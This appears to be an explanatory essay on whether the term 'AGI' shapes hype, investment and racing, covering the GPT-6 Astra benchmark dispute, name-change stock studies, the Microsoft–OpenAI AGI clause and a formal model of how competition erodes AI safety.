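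Schmidt's argument seems to need something like AGI, because a very good chatbot would not justify the emissions. But in two of Hanna and Bender's other examples, the speaker said "AI". Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, suggested that AI could help solve homelessness, and the investor Marc Andreessen said that it would "crash wages" and make goods almost free. Hanna and Bender write that "AI" inspired awe until marketers overused it, and that "AGI" now inspires it instead. The investor Masayoshi Son was already moving on to another term in January 2025, when he announced at the White House that AGI was coming very soon and that the goal after it was artificial superintelligence. If Hanna and Bender are right, dropping "AGI" would reduce exaggeration only until another term replaced it.

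The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It complains that people who offered technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the fix would work, whereas believers in AGI can leave the method to the AGI. But the institute also makes a historical comparison, which suggests that exaggerated claims don't depend on the word. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for broad advances in AI and worried that Japan would get there first. Officials overpromised, and the initiative failed even on its own terms, more than a decade before Gubrud coined "artificial general intelligence".

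In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no AI system will suddenly transform the economy by reaching a particular level of capability, because firms and institutions take years to learn how to use a new technology. On this view, very little would change immediately even if a company built a system that met a precise definition of AGI. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, is harsher. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him as calling AGI "an emperor with no clothes", and his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes it as an illusion that distorts digital governance and distracts from it.

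Critics can also spread exaggeration. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts and raises the alarm about them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. Doctorow likens this to selling them a mind-control ray, so anyone who warns the public that Facebook controls minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, makes the same charge against experts who say AGI might launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. The AI Now Institute agrees that such warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage people to adopt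 them.

This argument resembles Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had accelerated AGI, and it may well be right about the effect of some warnings. But it does not show that the warnings are false. A seller may profit from claiming that a product is dangerously powerful even if the claim is true. And not all the alarmed critics got their claims from sellers, since Good made his argument before there was anything to sell.

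These critics often appear together as opponents of AGI hype, though some of them would gain nothing from a change of vocabulary:

| Critic | Main objection | Would another word help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, on vagueness | To the word, because it hides disagreement and makes claims hard to test | Yes, if it had a precise meaning and fewer associations |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, on a single goal | To the goal, because it crowds out others | No |
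| Hanna and Bender | To the word and to the promises people make with it | Only until marketers gave the new word the same use |
| AI Now Institute | To the forecast that AGI is near and will solve hard problems | No, if people went on making the forecast |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | To the idea that crossing a threshold matters | No, if the new word also named a threshold |
| Vinsel | To critics who repeat sellers' forecasts | No |

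### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model's results included two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In the test, a system plays simple turn-based games that it has never seen, without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. It earns credit for finishing and for using few moves. People can solve all the games.

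ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two "harnesses", the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and it scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. These preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to keep them within the model's length limit. In this harness Astra scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000, and 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none".

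Both scores are real, but the Standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a customer could get out of Astra. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a case for the second kind of test. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

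The trouble started when people compared scores from the two different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and listed its 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two changed settings, which OpenAI said better matched real-world performance, but did not mention that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the unfair comparison.

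OpenAI's written claims about the test did not extend to AGI, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the company made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. But Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried's article does not mention ARC-AGI-3.

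In a quotation for OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But ARC Prize wrote on the same day, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

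Journalists differed in which score they put first. Buntz (2026) gave both scores, the lower one first, in his launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Three days later TNW wrote that OpenAI had "declared the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score". This goes further than the reported remarks, since Brockman does not seem to have based his claim on that test alone. Some of the criticism was exaggerated too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy "prompt optimization", but ARC Prize describes a change in what the model could remember and does not mention specially tuned prompts. Live Science also called the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW notes that it uses documented features that any developer can call.

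If ARC Prize had called its test "Unfamiliar Games 3" and Brockman had welcomed reporters to "the era of very capable agents", Astra would still have had the same two scores. OpenAI could still have put the higher one beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, and newspapers could still have copied it, so the misleading comparison did not depend on the word "AGI". But few people would have thought that a score in unfamiliar games settled whether a historic threshold had been crossed, and ARC Prize would not have needed to deny it. A reader who sees 99.9 per cent on an "AGI" test might well conclude that AGI is 99.9 per cent complete. This is a guess about readers, which researchers could test by showing people the same results under both names.

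The shared name also obscured that OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter, observes that OpenAI has a more relevant test of its own, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, but left the results out of the launch materials. The newsletter fairly adds that the omission does not prove that Astra falls short, and that a high score would not have proved AGI either. It also quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This is a good example of the Illusion of Consensus, since "AGI" meant different things in OpenAI's Charter, to Brockman and to ARC-AGI-3's designers.

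Other numbers from the launch show that companies have reasons to exaggerate unrelated to the word "AGI". Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five results had changed after publication. TNW recounts that Astra's rate of false statements in an internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", which means repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI thought the changes were more innocent, because teams are often still adjusting test settings in the last hours before a launch.

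The ARC-AGI-3 score had also changed, from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.9 per cent in the published version. The two figures probably come from different reasoning settings, since ARC Prize's results show that Astra scored 98.6 per cent at "max" and 99.9 per cent at "high". OpenAI states in its notes that it reports the best score at any setting. A company that wants to look better than its rivals would do the same on a test unrelated to AGI, such as one of spreadsheet skills.

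### Progress and the charge of hype

The strongest reply to the critics is that some claims they dismissed as hype now look cautious. Even ARC Prize, which designed ARC-AGI-3, underestimated AI systems. It had expected that people would still need fewer moves after the systems learned to finish the games. Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

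Mathematics is a harder case for the sceptics. In 2025 the AI Now Institute criticised companies for basing their claims on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. It said these tests measured only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions, and it cited scholars who argue that AI can only recombine what people have already made. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That score alone would not answer the criticism, but the company also published a new result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and Astra helped to reduce it to 186, a result nobody knew beforehand. Sceptics can still call the proof a recombination of existing mathematics, but that description also fits much of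 the mathematics done by humans.

It is harder to tell whether expert opinion from 2025 was right. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. Whether it counts against their view depends on how much of its improvement came from scale rather than new methods, and on what the researchers meant by AGI.

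The recent progress is also uneven. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can complete business tasks with several steps, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent. That is more than double Sol's 18.1, but it still leaves most of the work undone. The same announcement includes a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Those index scores alone give little sign of a new era. The most ambitious promises cannot be tested yet. Hanna and Bender mention Demis Hassabis's suggestion in 2025 that AI might help to cure all diseases within five to ten years, which nobody can judge before 2030.

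Progress therefore weakens the critics' forecasts much more than their complaints about vagueness. Objections to AGI as a single goal do not depend on how far away it is, and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is about what happens after a capability arrives. If a chief executive said in 2023, without good evidence, that AI would soon produce new mathematics, that was hype at the time, even though it came true. Still, when people's bold forecasts keep coming true, they deserve more credence the next time, and critics who keep predicting failure deserve less.

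Forecasts of AGI often cannot be checked in this way. The AI Now Institute quoted industry claims, from an article published in November 2024, that AGI was "as little as two years" away. Those two years are nearly up. The forecast was correct by Brockman's personal standard, but there is not yet enough evidence to call it correct by ARC Prize's definition. In February 2026, a commentary in Nature argued that AGI was already here, because AI should have to meet only the standard by which we recognise general intelligence in people. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that this assumes a machine which behaves intelligently is intelligent. A 2024 forecast that an AI system would improve the bound on gaps between primes within two years would not have led to such a dispute, because everyone would agree that it had happened.

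## Do labels attract investment?

Investors have to value companies before everyone agrees on whether AGI has arrived. If labels influence those valuations, the effect should show up in share prices. Companies sometimes change their names and little else, so economists can come closer to isolating the effect of a label here than in almost any other setting.

### Measuring what a name is worth

A share may rise on the day a company announces a new name simply because the whole market rose. Economists allow for this with an event study, which estimates an announcement's effect by comparing the share's actual return with the return they would have expected without it:

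**abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

The simplest estimate of the expected return is the return of the market on which the share trades. A more careful estimate also accounts for how strongly the share usually moves with the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for the days around the announcement. Researchers often start counting a few days before the announcement, in case the news leaked.

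Suppose that a furniture maker called Patio Goods announces that it will become Patio.com:

| Day | Actual return | Market return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day before | +3% | +1% | +2% |
| Day of the announcement | +25% | +2% | +23% |
| One day after | +6% | −1% | +7% |
| Two days after | −4% | +1% | −5% |
| Total | | | +27% |

The shares did 27 percentage points better than expected. Patio might have landed a large order that week, so one company proves little. Across many companies with different announcement dates, such coincidences tend to cancel out. But changes that regularly accompany a new name, such as a new business plan, do not cancel out, so the estimate includes their effects as well as the name's.

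### Dotcom names and blockchain names

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that switched to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' average cumulative abnormal return was about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. Two older studies of ordinary name changes had found gains of less than 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

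Companies made similar gains whether or not they did much business on the internet, which is the best evidence that investors were reacting to the name. If investors had been reacting to new plans, companies that already sold goods online should have gained less, because their internet business was already known.

Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the shares fell back afterwards and called the increase in value permanent. That looks too strong, because the companies changed their names during a boom in internet shares that ended in a crash in 2000, and a gain that lasts for the rest of a boom may not outlast it. The fund manager Owen Lamont also notes, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, that almost none of the 95 companies traded on a major exchange. A few eager buyers can push up the price of a small, rarely traded share. Rau, who co-wrote the study, has since written that in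 hot markets investors "go crazy" and buy firms with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

The next such fashion was for blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. In *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues compared 31 companies that took blockchain or cryptocurrency names between 2015 and 2019 with 51 that took other new names in the same period. They left out very small companies and those whose shares often went hours without a trade, which partly meets Lamont's objection to the dotcom sample. They used the return of the exchange on which each company traded as its expected return.

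On the first day, the companies with crypto names gained 32.1 per cent more than the market, and the others gained 5.5 per cent more. The difference of nearly 27 points is a better estimate of the crypto label's value than the full 32, because it excludes the gain from taking any new name. But the companies that chose crypto names may have differed from the rest in other ways. For the 11 companies that took crypto names in 2017, when the price of bitcoin was soaring, the one-day gain was 52.6 per cent, though a few extreme cases could account for much of this in such a small group. Shares in Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a drinks company, rose by almost 300 per cent when it became Long Blockchain Corp.

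These gains mostly disappeared. The average cumulative gain for the crypto names fell to 5 per cent after 20 trading days and 0.8 per cent after six months. The paper's summary calls the premium "persistent", but according to its results section, it vanishes after a quarter. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) similarly found abnormal gains that lasted two months and turned negative five months after the change. On average, anyone who bought the shares at the end of the first day and held them would have done much worse than the market.

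Akyildirim and colleagues found that most of these companies changed nothing except their name and image. But the companies also announced plans to enter the blockchain business when they changed their names, so investors could have been responding to the plans rather than the names.

Lamont gives some examples that avoid this problem because the companies did nothing. Shares in Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey industrial machinery company with no connection to Greenland, jumped by 24 per cent in January 2026 in response to political news about the territory. Late in 2024, when quantum computing became fashionable, shares in several companies that had "quantum" in their names but did not work on quantum computers also rose sharply. These companies had no new plans for investors to believe in, so their names must have caused most of the movement. Presumably many of the buyers were confused,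 and would not have bought if they had briefly checked what the company made.

Labels can therefore attract money, at least briefly. But managers choose to change a company's name when investors are excited about the new one, a practice finance researchers call "catering". In the early 1960s, when electronics and space were in fashion, American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone before offering its shares to the public. The shares rose from $2 to $14 within weeks. Studies of name changes therefore measure the effect of labels when they are most valuable, and a company that renamed itself Space-Tone today would probably gain nothing from it.

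### "AI" in company names and sales pitches

In 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it was moving into AI and would rename itself NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582 per cent in a day. Another company, Myseum, then announced that it would rename itself Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129 per cent, although its annual revenue was $550.

These cases were unusual, although they resemble the dotcom craze. Lamont counted 33 companies on major US exchanges that had taken AI-themed names since 2023: four that year, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in the first months of 2026. He lists 11 of the earlier ones, including The Singing Machine Company, which became Algorhythm Holdings. As far as he knows, none of the 11 had a spectacular jump. He did not do an event study, so he could have missed smaller gains, but gains on the dotcom scale would have been hard to miss. He thinks Allbirds was different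 because it was already a household name and so could become a "meme stock", a share that people buy largely because it is popular online.

Even the jump at Allbirds involved little money. The company's value rose from $22 million to $148 million, an increase equal to about one part in 38,000 of Nvidia's $4.8 trillion value. Lamont thinks that odd prices among tiny companies are still a clue to what investors like, as they were in 1999, when the network equipment maker Cisco was overpriced too. But nobody can apply the percentage gain at Allbirds to Nvidia, whose investors can look at its sales, which were $216 billion a year.

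Unlisted start-ups have no daily share price, so evidence about them is rougher. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European companies classified as AI start-ups and found no evidence in about 40 per cent of them that AI was important to what the company offered. It also reported that AI start-ups raised between 15 and 50 per cent more in funding rounds than other software companies. That extra funding was an average that included companies with real AI, which may have deserved it, and outsiders such as data providers had often applied the label. The two findings therefore do not prove that a false label increased funding by up to 50 per cent, as newspapers claimed. The comparison is also out of date, because a start-up can now pay to use a capable model from OpenAI or Anthropic and, within an afternoon, truthfully claim to use AI.

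AI washing means overstating the use of AI in a product or business to attract customers or investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced its first settlements over AI washing. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over what the commission said were false claims about how they used AI. These cases are good evidence that companies expect such claims to attract money, but weaker evidence that they do. The cases also concern false statements about capability more than vocabulary, because an adviser that falsely claimed to choose investments with "machine learning" would have misled its clients just as badly.

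### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For years, the best-known contract to use the term "AGI" penalized the investor if AGI was achieved, though one might expect a reward if the term attracts investors. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

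This meant that somebody had to be able to tell when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter's definition was not concrete enough for that. An unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly supplied the $100 billion profit test that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention. According to documents seen by The Information, a technology news site, that figure was roughly the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to.

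The $100 billion profit test required only that OpenAI's systems be able to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have met it before earning the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to a requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. People often leave out both details when they say AGI was defined as $100 billion in profits. Microsoft had an obvious interest in the test, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until OpenAI's investors could expect their full return.

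In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a revised agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also kept its rights to models and products for some years after AGI, so it had less to lose. In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms:

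| What Microsoft receives | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first | Absent from the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap |

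The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. That is the natural reading, because a payment that continues regardless of technical progress can't also stop when AGI arrives.

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Those terms had changed by the time Greg Brockman made his remarks about AGI in September 2026, and OpenAI no longer had anything to gain under the published terms by declaring it. Getting out of the Microsoft agreement was therefore not a reason for his remarks, though he may have had other commercial reasons.

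The clause moved a great deal of money because of its terms, not because it used the label "AGI". If the lawyers had called the threshold "Milestone 1" and kept the same profit test or the same panel, the companies would have owed each other the same amounts. The clause also made OpenAI a worse investment, since Microsoft stood to lose part of its reward if the technology succeeded. Microsoft invested anyway, and by October 2025 its stake was worth about $135 billion. When the two companies had to agree on what would happen to their money, they replaced the vague term with a number, then a panel, and finally dates.

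Part of Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI might have depended on OpenAI reaching AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that $35 billion might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. When the companies signed the deal, Amazon disclosed only that it would have to invest the $35 billion if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or went public. GeekWire found that the public filing blacks out the definition of the milestone.

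Sam Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but he may only have been ruling out a clause like Microsoft's, since a payment due on reaching AGI would not stop a deal. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had invested the full amount by the end of July 2026, before any listing and without explaining why. This does not show that OpenAI had met a milestone, because the agreement let Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time.

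### Paying for superintelligence in advance

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a striking example of a company that raised money on a promise. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. That September it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. By February 2025 it was negotiating a valuation of over $30 billion and, as Fortune (2025) noted, had no revenue. It later raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, still without a product. According to The Decoder, even its investors had learned little about its research.

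SSI is a useful test of whether labels attract investment because it had no product. Investors were not paying for sales, and they could hardly have been paying for a model that outperformed its rivals. But Sutskever's reputation is another possible explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributes investors' interest to his track record and the company's unusual approach. An account of the funding round on OODA Loop describes it as part of investors' appetite for AI start-ups led by prominent researchers. The Decoder saw a similar trend at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. That company's name contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence".

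Some investors also had reasons to back SSI that didn't depend on its name. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* describes a wave of strategic investments by large technology companies in start-ups that need huge amounts of computing power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just agreed to sell SSI access to its AI chips, so it was investing in a customer.

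SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in a few months while its name stayed the same, which suggests that the name doesn't explain the increase. The word "superintelligence" might have become more fashionable in that time, but only a very large change would account for a sixfold rise. The name is more likely to have helped at the start, when investors could see from one word how ambitious the company was.

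The idea of superintelligence probably mattered more than the word. Suppose an investor thought that SSI had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a $3.2 trillion company and would otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the wait and the need to raise more money along the way, SSI would then be worth:

**0.01 × $3.2 trillion = $32 billion**

An investor who had never heard the term "superintelligence" could do the same calculation after being told that SSI might build machines that outthink everyone. But a label could still have a large effect on the valuation of a company like this. If an exciting name made the investor put the chance of success at 2 per cent instead of 1, the valuation would double to $64 billion. That mistake would be hard to correct because nobody has good evidence about which figure is right, whereas Patio.com's investors could at least have checked how much furniture it sold.

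OpenAI's funding is harder to interpret, because the company already had a very successful product by the time Amazon invested. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users. An investor could have backed OpenAI for the product alone and regarded talk of AGI as a distraction. Spending on AI also grew while companies were moving away from the term "AGI", which suggests that the money did not depend on it.

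No study seems to isolate the effect of the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" on funding. The evidence from dotcom and blockchain names makes some effect plausible, especially among small investors who act quickly and know little about the company. It doesn't show how large the effect would be on a venture capital firm that spends weeks talking to the founders, or on Microsoft's lawyers. Event studies can't measure the effect while the AI companies are private, because their valuations change only when they raise money or their shareholders sell. These events are often months apart, and in between the companies also release models, hire researchers and win customers.

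Researchers could instead run an experiment with professional investors. They would show all the investors the same description of a start-up's founders, results and plans, but randomly tell some that it was building "AGI" and others that it was building "very capable general models". The difference between the two groups' offers would be the label's effect, at least for investors who were not spending real money. For listed companies, the US government might unintentionally provide a test if it carried out its threat to make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory through the securities regulator. Companies would then no longer be choosing the label when it suited them, and if the rule applied to some companies earlier than others, economists could compare the two groups.

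## Does the vocabulary push companies and states to race?

An investor who pays in advance for superintelligence presumably wants the company to build it before its competitors do. That alone is ordinary competition, which often gives customers better products. It becomes racing when a company skips, say, a month of safety tests to launch before a rival.

Words could encourage racing by making AI look like a contest that somebody can win permanently. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that "race" suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive advantage for the winner. Few technologies have worked like that, and electricity did not. "AGI" can suggest a finish line because it sounds like a point that one either has or has not reached, and "superintelligence" suggests an enormous prize for reaching it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China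 AI Race*, describes American strategy as resting on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent advantage.

Another Lowy Institute article takes this reasoning much further. It assumes that getting AGI first brings an almost limitless advantage, and concludes that the United States and China each have a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system just to stop the other from launching first.

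### How a race reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out when that conclusion follows. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

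Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- Its own AI works: 1
- Another team's AI works: 1 − e
- Any team's AI causes a disaster: 0

The letter e stands for "enmity", or how much each team minds another team winning. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. How safe that is depends on when the second team would rather overtake than let the leader win:

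1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. If it overtakes by a hair, its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

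The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1:

**leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e**

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.2) or not (0.5 × 0.6). If enmity doubled to 0.8 and the leader stayed at 0.5, the second team would expect only 0.1 from letting the leader win but still 0.3 from overtaking. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25, which raises the chance of a disaster to 75 per cent even though no team's technology has changed.

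| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

Extra teams raise the chance of a disaster because they tend to shrink the best team's lead. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.6, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.2 when there are two teams and 0.1 when there are five. At an enmity of 0.8, this raises the average chance of a disaster from 75 to 87.5 per cent.

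Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capability can increase the risk of disaster. If the two teams in this example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of a disaster would be 62.5 per cent instead of 75. They call this an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense.

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or between Washington and Beijing. The model also assumes much of what is in dispute, including a finish line, a single winner and a trade-off between safety and speed. Kapoor and Narayanan, who deny that AGI is a milestone, could accept the algebra and still think that the model doesn't describe AI.

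### Where a word could enter the model

Terms such as "AGI" matter in this model only if they change the enmity between teams, the number of teams, or what the teams believe about the lead.

Enmity is the most likely of the three. Someone convinced that the winner will dominate the world will mind losing much more than someone who expects the winner to sell more software. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the enmity term, e, in their derivation is the trailing team's. If the United States leads, the safety of its AI therefore depends on how much China minds an American victory. American talk of dominance could make American AI less safe by alarming China, even if nobody in Washington believed it.

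Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes exactly how such language can push states to race. However, the words that caused the trouble were "race" and "dominance", not "AGI".

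Enmity could even exceed 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

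A term such as "AGI" might also attract more teams. Rendall and colleagues cite a count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020. But the count does not show how many would have existed without the term, and presumably few had enough money to challenge the leaders.

A vague term makes it easier to bluff about the lead. If a rival announces that it has nearly achieved AGI, a leader that is 0.2 ahead may think it is only 0.1 ahead. At an enmity of 0.4, it would then needlessly cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.25. Such mistakes are likely with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it as they can count planes or missiles. A claim to a particular score on a particular test would be easier to check.

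The model also gives some support to the case for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to gain a healthy lead, because it could then use some of that lead to work on safety. In the table, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.8 reduces the chance of a disaster from 75 to 50 per cent. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the leader wants to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Trying to pull ahead might also increase China's enmity and cancel part of the benefit.

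### Is the race with China a fiction?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was among the first papers to study race talk as a risk in itself. It distinguished the dangers of a race narrative from those of an actual race, and warned that people might cut corners on safety and governance or that conflict might become more likely. It also considered other ways of describing the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration. But it recognised that the rhetoric partly reflected real events. Companies were competing for a limited number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

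AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, says that many people may be building AI as fast as they can even though speed isn't their best selfish strategy. Some of them may be making a mistake. People who say they are in a race often use that claim to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. In the model, a team with an enmity of 0.1 and a lead of 0.2 gains nothing by skimping on safety, even if its chief executive calls the situation a race.

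Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that later became a book chapter. He argues, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI, but he considers it a fiction that both are trying to win this race. He thinks the fiction is dangerous because it could come true. If Americans describe AI as too powerful for a rival to have, they create pressure to put speed before safety, and China may conclude that it has to race too.

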